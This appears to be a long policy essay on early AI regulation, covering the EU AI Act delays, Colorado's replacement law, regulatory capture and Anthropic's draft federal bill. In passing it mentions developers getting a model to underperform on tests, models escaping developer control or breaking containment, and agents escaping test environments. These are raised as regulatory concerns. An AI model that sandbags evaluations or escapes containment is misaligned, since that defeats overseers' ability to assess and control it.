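The main official reason for the delay was that the EU wasn't ready to enforce the rules. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, saying that standards and guidelines had to be in place first. The amendment's recitals also mention delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500. Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer cited in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original date was practically impossible to meet.

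The Omnibus also made parts of the Act stricter. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus bans systems designed to create realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. It also lets the EU's AI Office investigate companies, carry out inspections and impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for continuing breaches. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

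Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, nevertheless calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that delaying the duties doesn't solve this. Readers who think the duties are about right will object more to the delay than to the duties themselves. Either way, the delay is evidence only that the EU can move a deadline, which is much easier than agreeing on different duties.

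Postponing rules can also lock in poor choices. A high-risk system released before the new deadline falls under the EU's AI Act only if its design later changes significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, saying that a hiring system released before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that companies now have a reason to release their riskiest systems early. The original Act contained the same exemption, but a later deadline lets more systems qualify. Few companies leave their software unchanged for long, so how many systems stay exempt permanently will depend on what counts as a significant change.

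### What European experts expected

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed European experts in mid-2024 about what would keep the AI Act up to date. They used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey meant to bring out disagreements rather than produce a consensus. They invited 203 people, and 29 answered at least one of the two rounds. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups.

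In the first round, 81 per cent thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. About a third thought the Act's approach of sorting uses by risk was likely to last, a quarter thought it unlikely, and the rest chose the middle of the scale.

In the second round, respondents rated how important various features were for keeping the law flexible and up to date. Adequate enforcement resources came first, with 84 per cent rating them important, followed by regular updating through secondary legislation, with 78 per cent. Sixty-one per cent rated a technology-neutral definition of AI important. Regulatory sandboxes, which Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues consider one of the Act's main sources of flexibility, came last with 50 per cent. In the same round, 80 per cent disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation through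 standards and codes of practice.

Only 18 or 19 people answered each question in the second round, so the gap between 61 and 50 per cent is two people. One respondent worked in industry, which probably affected the result on self-regulation. A survey of opinions also can't establish what makes a law last. Still, the experts' emphasis on resources looks more justified after the Omnibus, because late standards and unprepared authorities delayed the high-risk duties. Ojanen and colleagues feared that the Omnibus proposal might take enforcement tools away from the authorities, but the final version gave the AI Office more such tools.

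### Colorado and China

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in May 2024. It dealt with algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems based on characteristics such as race or age. The law borrowed the EU's idea of high-risk systems and required companies that used them to assess their impact, run a risk-management programme and notify the people affected. Governor Jared Polis and AI companies soon complained that it went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*. The state then delayed the law's start from February to June 2026.

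The law never took effect. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. Senators introduced a replacement on 1 May, the House approved it 57 to 6 on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the impact assessments and instead requires companies to tell people when an automated system is involved in an important decision about them, such as one on a job or a loan. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain why within 30 days, and they can ask for a person to review the decision. The law is due to apply from January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that a court challenge by xAI could delay it.

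PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law as a correction that shifts attention from the technology to its effects on people. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

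China's early rules became outdated even faster. On 25 November 2022 its internet regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for technology that generates or alters text, images and sound. The rules required companies to label synthetic content. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, and by 15 August 2023 new Chinese measures were in force that used the term "generative AI". Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, considers this a striking example of regulation becoming obsolete.

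China's 2023 measures use different terms from its earlier rules but keep the main duty, telling companies to label AI-generated images and video as those rules require. China could add to its rules quickly partly because the regulator didn't need legislative approval. A democracy can delegate similar powers to an agency, though the public then has less say over how the agency uses them.

### Do the revisions settle the matter?

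| Rule | What changed | Did it apply before the change? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | No |
| Colorado's law of 2024 | Replaced by a narrower law | No |
| China's deep synthesis rules | Supplemented by measures on generative AI | Yes, since January 2023 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Kept, with stronger enforcement | Yes, since August 2025 |

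An early AI rule need not be permanent. The EU postponed its high-risk duties and Colorado replaced its law, but both did so before the rules had applied to anyone. Companies defend a rule after they have spent money on obeying it, and few had yet spent enough. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) notes that Colorado's replacement also removed a legal protection for companies that followed recognised risk-management standards. Removing the protection would have been harder if thousands of companies had been relying on it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models will be a better test of lock-in, because developers have been complying with them since 2025.

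Neither legislature learned from experience with its rule. If a law never required an impact assessment, nobody can learn from it whether such assessments prevent discrimination. Colorado's legislators changed course easily, as Collingridge advised, but without finding out whether they had made a mistake. They were responding to objections, a lawsuit and pressure from Washington. They may well have been right to change the law, but they would probably have faced much the same pressure even if the original had been good.

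Repeated revision can also discourage organisations from preparing early. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* says that many organisations will have to revisit their compliance plans. Those that prepared earliest wasted the most effort, so next time they may wait to see whether the deadline holds. If a legislature often moves its deadlines, organisations could take its later rules less seriously, including good ones. However, if the EU had moved more slowly, it might have had no duties for general-purpose models in force by 2026.

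The evidence on copying is mixed. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects Colorado's reversal to the EU's postponement. A strong link is doubtful because Colorado's senators introduced their bill six days before the EU reached its deal, though they knew what the Commission had proposed. If the EU did influence Colorado, copying spread the correction as well as the original rule.

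Political support also proved more durable than the lock-in argument suggests, at least in the states. Rodriguez passed a second law by a large margin, and Scott Wiener passed SB 53 a year after the veto of SB 1047. The EU looks less encouraging, because in February 2025 the Commission announced it would drop a proposed AI Liability Directive, which the experts in the Delphi study had still considered an important addition. It is hard to know whether the effort spent on the AI Act caused this, because the EU's priorities were shifting towards competitiveness anyway.

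### Too little knowledge, or too late?

Leicht wrote *A Moving Target* just after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. He was glad it failed, but he didn't think anyone knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively. He wrote that if the American government had asked him for an ideal policy, he could not have given a very strong answer. Even the choice between regulating models, whole systems or companies depends on which technical approach wins. For example, legislators should define a powerful system differently if its abilities come mainly from inference rather than from the main training.

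Leicht doubts that officials could tell in time which approach will last. They can see who owns the chips, but the same chips serve many purposes, and nobody could have predicted reasoning models from the ownership of data centres. Actual harms or effects on jobs are easier to observe, but they may appear too late if a new method suddenly makes models much more capable.

He also considers rules that might avoid the problem. He supports transparency requirements, which make sense under any technical approach, but thinks they are politically weak because a politician who describes an enormous danger and then proposes reporting duties isn't very convincing. He objects to if-then rules because a vague condition creates uncertainty for companies, while developers could manipulate a precise one, for instance by getting a model to underperform on the test. Legislators would also get little credit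 for a law that does nothing at first.

His argument is persuasive against a detailed code for all of AI, and he doesn't claim that it rules out more modest steps such as building state capacity. But he may be too pessimistic about prediction. In the same essay, he wrote that the technology seemed to be heading towards agents trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which would use large amounts of inference to work alone for long periods. That still describes the leading systems of late 2026. A law based on his forecast would have applied to roughly the right kind of system for more than a year, though he could not have known this when he wrote.

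The main reply to Leicht is that a government can also lock in poor choices by doing nothing. One concern raised in the Delphi study was that if governments wait until a technology is widespread, the market may settle into an "unsafe equilibrium" that is even harder to change. The example was chatbots like ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people now use even though they fit badly with the EU's data-protection law. This could happen because, as Callander describes, industries turn growth into political power. The exemption for high-risk systems already on the European market creates the same problem in law.

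Legislators who try to repeal a bad rule may face opposition from companies that profit from it. If they have passed no rule, they have nothing to repeal, but they still face an industry that has grown used to freedom. Bryan and Teodoridis would limit advance restrictions to specific, foreseeable and preventable harms, and would otherwise rely more on making companies liable for the harm they cause. This keeps more technical paths open and works well for harms that a company can pay for, but it is much less suitable for a catastrophe that would cost more than any company is worth.

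### When a national rule blocks correction

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, can make a weak rule harder to correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress passes a weak AI law and has a 30 per cent chance of strengthening it within five years. Suppose also that, whatever Congress does, a large state has a 50 per cent chance of passing a stronger law in that time. If states are free to act, the chance that at least one of them corrects the weakness is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 per cent. If the federal law overrides state law, the chance is 30 per cent. A large state's law can affect the whole country because a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for customers in that state.

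Federal preemption can also remove mistakes in state law. A sensible federal law would have overridden a flawed state law like Colorado's without a lawsuit, and a company that sells nationally would have one set of duties instead of fifty. When many states legislate, at least one is also more likely to pass a harmful law.

Much of the risk depends on how far federal law overrides state law. A federal law can set a minimum and let states go further, as Trahan's November outline of the FRONTIER Act would, or it can set a maximum. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have blocked state laws without replacing them with national rules. Leicht called this kind of policy inelegant and ineffective, because governments might urgently need to act on AI at any point. A maximum is easier to defend when the national law is strong and Congress revises it regularly, but Congress has left Section 230 largely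 unchanged for thirty years.

The EU has a similar problem. The AI Act prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on the AI systems it covers, with some exceptions such as protections for workers. A government that disagreed with postponing the high-risk duties could not simply apply them to credit scoring in its own country. The EU also took eight months to change a set of dates, while Colorado replaced its law within two weeks of the new bill's introduction.

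## Does early engagement serve the leading companies?

Anthropic wrote one of the federal bills that would override state laws on AI. When Politico obtained the draft in October 2026, critics accused the company of weakening the rules it claimed to want. Six weeks later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stricter rules, and other critics accused him of trying to shut out competitors. Both groups feared regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry's interests over the public's, but one expected it to produce weak rules and the other strict ones.

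### Too strict or too weak?

Economists have long argued that established companies may welcome strict rules. A rule that costs every company the same amount hurts small ones most, so an incumbent can benefit overall despite the cost. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours market solutions, applies a version of this theory called "Bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. The name comes from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. In this account, the Baptists are sincere AI safety advocates, and the bootleggers are large developers that may profit from the rules those advocates win.

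Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals. He argued that rules for companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut out new competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The opposite fear is that companies support an early, weak law to prevent a strict one. A law that requires only what the leading companies already do costs them almost nothing and lets politicians say they have acted. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, report a former congressional staffer's view that large companies may want such a law, partly because it would force competitors to match them. The law could therefore burden smaller firms while being too weak to protect the public.

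A company's support for a law is poor evidence that it wants to keep rivals out or forestall stricter rules, since a company that feared its own technology would support one too. If incumbents want to keep rivals out, they would probably resist exemptions for small firms and favour licences or other fixed costs, and fewer companies would probably enter the market afterwards. If they want to forestall stricter rules, they would probably back bills that require little more than they already do, try to have those bills override stronger state laws, and oppose tougher proposals, perhaps more in private than in public.

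### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who had worked on AI policy in government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it applied.

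One of the two thought developers weren't yet trying to keep rivals out because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products. That reason no longer holds, because Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The other said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a good point.

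The researchers also asked how companies influence policy. These were the most common answers:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies publish safety policies that become the starting point for laws |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately or at dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and supply computing power |
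| Information management | 9 | Developers withhold details of their models and training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles or co-host media events |

Early engagement is closely tied to agenda-setting. For example, people interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments would set the terms for regulation. The researchers add that such self-regulation can often be beneficial. But the company that publishes the first safety framework also gives legislators a template, and California's SB 53 later required large developers to write and follow such frameworks.

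Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The researchers count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence, and in early 2024 there were hardly any rules to judge. The sample was small and not random, and the study deliberately left out ways industry influence might help the public.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map such influence through the news. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, jobs for former officials, research funding and hyping technology, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Arguments against regulation often accompanied these instances. The two most common were the claim that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape, in 15.

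The count depends heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Twenty-five came from a collection of stories about AI regulation assembled by experts, and the other 75 were Reuters articles published around the time of the first three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Reuters may have missed a lot of lobbying, since much of it is private, or the experts may have collected unusually striking cases.

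The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. This makes the final list more careful, but another pair of readers might well have produced a different one.

Some of the 27 mechanisms aren't capture in the sense used by Wei's team. For example, a company that ignores copyright law may be behaving badly, but that doesn't change the law. Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture occurs, so the 249 instances are best read as a catalogue of tactics. They are still some evidence of which way companies push policy, because we would expect companies that want fewer rules to complain about red tape.

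Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit them for economic or political advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Metcalf for three features that make AI prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. This is a good argument for watching who writes the rules, but a weaker one for having no rules, because all three features would remain and the companies would then decide everything themselves.

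The history of American state laws fits the fear that early engagement leads to weak rules better than the fear that it leads to strict ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Company lobbying may have caused this, but legislators who were unsure about the risks might also have started with what companies had already shown to be workable, roughly as advocates of cautious regulation recommend.

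### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

The best-known evidence that digital rules can favour large companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the EU in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded the web technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after that date.

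A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so supplier concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of the increase came from suppliers owned by Google and Facebook. The usual measure of concentration adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. It would rise by about as much if the shares of four firms went from 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent to 46, 34, 14 and 6 per cent.

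Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, though the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators scrutinised most. Websites might have returned to small suppliers because those suppliers had learned to comply, or because nobody seemed to be punishing violations. If the second explanation is right, a strictly enforced law could favour large companies for longer.

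*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, found larger effects on entry. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019, they estimated that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Both studies mainly compare the periods before and after the law, so other changes at the time could explain part of their findings.

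These results carry over only partly to rules for frontier AI, because the GDPR applies to small businesses as well as large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with an AI law costs any company $20 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion research budget, 2 per cent of a $1 billion budget and 40 per cent of a $50 million budget. If the law exempts companies that spend less than $1 billion on research, the company with the $50 million budget pays nothing. The law still takes a larger share of a new frontier developer's budget than of an established one's, but a cost of 2 per cent is unlikely to decide whether the new developer enters the market.

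An exemption might not protect small firms completely. In the GDPR study, websites themselves dropped small suppliers, probably because they worried about their own compliance. A hospital or bank could similarly prefer an AI developer that has passed an official audit, even if the law exempts smaller developers from audits. Legislators could also lower the threshold later. So the fear of barriers has some basis, but it applies much more to broad rules on AI products than to rules for a handful of frontier developers.

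### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft helps test both charges because it shows, in legal language, what a leading developer asked for. It grew out of a policy framework that the company published in June 2026. That framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The compute threshold is lower than the 10²⁶ operations in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, but the financial tests would exempt nearly all small companies, almost certainly including Le Pogam's startup.

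The draft would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Evaluators registered with the department would review each company regularly and report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

The most disputed part is the power to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under Anthropic's bill, the government could do this only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary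 of Commerce could issue the order directly.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's SB 53, where they help define the catastrophes that a company's safety framework must address. Anthropic's draft instead uses them to determine when the government may intervene. It is reasonable to tell a company to plan for a disaster of that size, but officials may want to stop a model before they can prove that such a disaster is imminent.

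Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that companies could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That condition prevents an obvious bribe, but a company could still replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, and the lenient one would know this without being told.

The draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and reports of critical incidents. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic had supported. In June 2025, Amodei also called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules "too blunt" (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*).

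In June 2026 the company held that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. The October draft would have stopped states from going further on audits or disclosure, which contradicts that position only if the draft's federal rules are not strong. Those rules include a power to halt a model, which SB 53 lacks. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, although he also called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done.

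### Anthropic's explanation

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics soon after the leak. The blogger thezvi reproduces his statement and replies point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill. Anthropic sent a few of them a draft, which did not include everything the company hoped would become law.

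He said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws to make clear that states keep an important role, such as setting standards for evaluators. He pointed out that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't restrain the states at all. On stopping models, he wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency while protecting companies from abuse of a substantial power. He acknowledged that the bar mustn't be so high that the government never uses the power when it is needed.

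Anthropic had unusually good reasons to want a judge involved. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as The Straits Times notes. The draft would bar other federal agencies from halting a model on their own. Cimino said the draft would leave the government's other national security powers in place, so it is unclear whether it would prevent another suspension like June's. Either way, Anthropic would benefit from limits on a power that officials had just used against it. Legislators should keep that interest in mind when they judge the limits, though it doesn't make the limits wrong.

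thezvi objects that workplace and chemical hazards, which Cimino offered as comparisons, are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He would let officials halt a model immediately and argue about it in court afterwards. He also complains that under the draft's thresholds the Hugging Face breach would have triggered nothing, though everyone now agrees that a company should report such an event. Cimino's statement partly answers this, because he says the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. He adds that a court could halt a model used only inside the company, and thezvi accepts that this is a big improvement.

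His more persuasive objection is about bargaining. The first draft of a bill affects where negotiations begin, and Anthropic circulated a compromise when the summer's incidents had strengthened the case for regulation and Congress seemed likely to change hands. A company that wanted the strictest bill it could get would probably have asked for more, but one that wanted some law passed quickly might also have started with a compromise.

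### The proposals of 30 November

In his essay of 30 November, which also explained Anthropic's decision to delay its next model, Amodei asked for considerably more. He set out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block those with unacceptable risks. Evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build its successors, and would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

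| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 | Principles, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When may the government stop a model? | When it poses an unacceptable risk | When it poses an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a judge agrees | When it poses an unacceptable risk, after a defined administrative process |
| Who examines the company? | An independent evaluator that the company hires | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | Government agencies or licensed evaluators, plus evaluators inside the company |
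| What happens to state laws? | States keep full authority unless a strong federal law passes | Federal law overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | States remain largely free to go further |

According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents the principles as a minimum and opposes broad limits on state laws. Cimino had said in October that the company's ideas about pacing were too new to be in the bill. That explains why the draft had no waiting period, but not why it made models so much harder to stop than the June framework had suggested.

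Bullock liked the essay but was much harsher about the company than he had been in October. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, he said Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which did none of the sensible things in the essay. He found it implausible that the company had written a weak bill by accident, and argued that its past lobbying was consistent with wanting to race ahead with as little democratic oversight as possible.

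That last claim goes too far. Anthropic opposed the ban on state laws in 2025 and supported SB 53, and a company that wanted as little oversight as possible would have had no reason to do either. But its support for transparency laws fits a weaker version of his charge, since those laws mostly required things it already did. Bullock has held other people's bills to the same standard. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he judged Trahan and Obernolte's Great American AI Act worse than nothing as written, because it would override so many state laws.

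He also proposed writing the strong bill that Amodei describes to see whether Anthropic would publicly support it. Amodei has promised to make the principles one of his top priorities. Anthropic's response to a specific bill, with its costs written into the text, would be better evidence of that commitment than another essay.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time because regulators would approve some dangerous models by mistake, and the approval might reassure people who would otherwise have objected. They call this danger "a sort of safety-washing or regulatory capture". It could happen without any company lobbying for it, so the objection would stand even if Anthropic were completely sincere.

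The warning is serious, but it doesn't show that approval is worse than the present arrangement, which lets companies release the same models without it. Much depends on whether regulators ever reject a model. If they approved every one for several years, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the process was only for show. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, another safety group, made the related criticism that the proposed waiting period was too short and would still let progress accelerate dramatically.

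Others think the principles would mainly hurt Anthropic's competitors. An equal waiting period for all companies tends to preserve their existing ranking, so it favours whoever is ahead. Anthropic was not obviously ahead. According to Freedom Bunker, Google said in November that its Gemini 4 Neon model ranked first on an index of coding agents. The rule would also restrict Anthropic's own work, since its Claude models write more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its systems.

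Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, alleges that Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruism movement would directly control the institutions that carried out the regulation. Funding and friendships don't amount to control, but AI evaluation is a small field in which people often know each other and share donors. A law that relies on outside evaluators therefore needs rules about conflicts of interest, whichever company proposes it.

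### Lobbying and election money

Like Anthropic, OpenAI offered Congress a plan. Its June 2026 blueprint proposed what the company called "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). This could spread useful protections to the whole country. But a federal law that copies modest state laws and prevents states from improving on them could forestall stricter rules.

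Most of the money in this debate comes from industry. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them in 2023. That year, 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. These figures measure access rather than success, and companies have many legitimate reasons to meet officials whose rules will affect them.

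Companies trying to catch up lobby too. In Europe, the French developer Mistral sought an exemption in the AI Act with the help of Cédric O, a former digital minister. Mistral was much smaller than the American leaders, and Cédric O argued partly that having a French competitor was in the national interest. A government that worries only about the largest incumbents could fail to notice when a favoured challenger obtains a weak rule.

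Most election spending has gone to the side that wants lighter rules. Birhane and colleagues describe a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta put $65 million into its own effort for the 2026 midterm elections. It then got $25 million back, which is unusual, according to a report that thezvi quotes. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

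Elon Musk, who owns xAI, gave far more than any of these, contributing $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. But he had many interests besides AI, so the whole sum can't be counted as spending on AI policy.

The spending is another reason to worry more about weak rules than strict ones. If most large developers and investors thought strict rules would protect them from competition, they would not pay so much to prevent them. Anthropic is the main exception, and its draft bill exempted small companies. This doesn't prove that the companies have captured federal policy, because Congress has passed no AI safety law for them to distort. Industry influence could be one reason Congress hasn't passed one, but Democrats' objections to overriding state laws and Trump's own opposition also played a part.

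### Do officials need the companies' knowledge?

The usual defence of close contact between regulators and companies is that officials can't write sensible rules about technology they don't understand. Wei and colleagues accept much of this argument and call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. A government that refused to consult developers would make avoidable mistakes, such as requiring a test that doesn't work.

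But the people who supply the knowledge also have something to gain from how officials use it, as *Law Proofing the Future* points out. An interviewee in Wei's study described a congressional hearing on cryptocurrency at which an exchange sent former senior officials to testify. They gave Congress useful information from experience, mixed with claims that suited their employer, and members had no easy way to tell the two apart.

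Technical discussions can also favour companies even when everyone is truthful. The same interviewee compared debating AI companies on engineering details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The companies have more of the numbers and can produce new ones, so critics seem to be losing even when their concern is about what risks society should accept. Civil society groups may then drop out of a debate in which they have a legitimate stake.

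This suggests that officials should consult companies about some questions much more than others. Anthropic knows better than almost anyone how an agent escapes from a test environment, so it should help describe that event in a reporting rule. It has no special authority on whether the government should wait for a risk of 50 deaths before acting, or on who should choose the evaluators, because those are judgements about how to share risk and power between companies and the public.

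Officials can also give more weight to what a company says against its own interest, as the regulator does in Callander and Li's model. A developer that reports an embarrassing breach is more credible than one that says a proposed rule is unworkable. Staff who can test models themselves reduce the need to guess which claims to believe, but they are independent only if somebody other than the industry pays them. Technology companies helped fund the positions of some congressional staff who worked on AI.

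### Does acting early make capture more likely?

Early rules may be easier to capture because few people are paying attention. An interviewee at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the period before anyone has drafted a law may matter most because it determines how everyone frames the problem, and that powerful companies have the best access then. The R Street Institute adds that nobody represents entrepreneurs who haven't yet started their companies.

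Other pressures grow over time. Another interviewee expected companies to compete to hire the officials who wrote the first AI rules, because those officials would know how to interpret the rules and whom to call. Similarly, Callander argues that industries turn growth into political power.

The R Street Institute proposes to avoid regulatory capture by leaving more of AI governance to private arrangements, such as industry standards and insurance. It argues that competing providers would lose customers if their assurances proved unreliable. This may work for defects that customers notice quickly, but it is much less promising for rare catastrophes, because a lenient provider could keep its customers for years before anything went wrong, and most of the victims might never have bought the product. Private governance would also give the companies more control over their own rules, which people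 who fear weak early laws are trying to prevent.

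## How can early measures be kept open to correction?

The EU and Colorado changed their AI rules easily, but they did so before the rules had applied to anyone, so neither learned whether the rules worked. Correcting a rule requires the power to change it, but somebody also has to notice the mistake. The people in charge then have to respond to that evidence rather than to whoever is pressing them hardest, because a rule that is easier to change is also easier to change for bad reasons.

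### Adaptive and anticipatory regulation

In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. Officials adopt a rule, collect information about its effects, review it periodically and update it. This approach suits technologies that officials understand poorly at first and that keep changing. It suits extreme outcomes less well, because learning from experience would mean living through a catastrophe. For those outcomes, Wiener recommends that governments specify the outcome in advance and use scenarios to plan for it. He also expects some companies to evade rules or campaign against them, so he wants governments to prepare to cope with harms as well as prevent them.

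The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, puts more weight on looking ahead. In *Steering AI's Future*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) apply the OECD's framework for anticipatory governance to AI. The framework has five elements: shared values, information about where the technology is heading, engagement with the people it affects, flexible regulation and international cooperation. One OECD expert group listed 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy responses, then named ten of each as priorities. The priority risks range from cyberattacks to growing inequality, so preparing for all ten would still be an enormous task.

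The framework's main tool for flexible regulation is the sandbox, which Norway and Singapore have tried for AI. Companies typically get about six months' relief from some legal requirements while they work with a regulator, who finds out whether the law needs changing. But the regulator may lack the expertise to learn much, and only a few companies can take part.

There is little evidence that either approach improves results. Perset and colleagues mostly describe the OECD's own initiatives and acknowledge that many government efforts are still at an early stage. Wiener explains why a fixed rule is likely to go out of date, but governments might still use flexible ones badly. The best historical support is probably the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA, which officials relaxed as evidence of safety came in. But Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research has lasted well even though it is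 not easy to change.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of a fixed rule that failed to anticipate new technology. Congress passed a law on home taping of music in 1992, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that fear of new technologies regularly produces brittle, specialised rules that also entrench incumbents. Flexible rules address the brittleness but could make the entrenchment worse, because a large company can more easily afford lawyers to follow every revision.

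### Measures that produce knowledge

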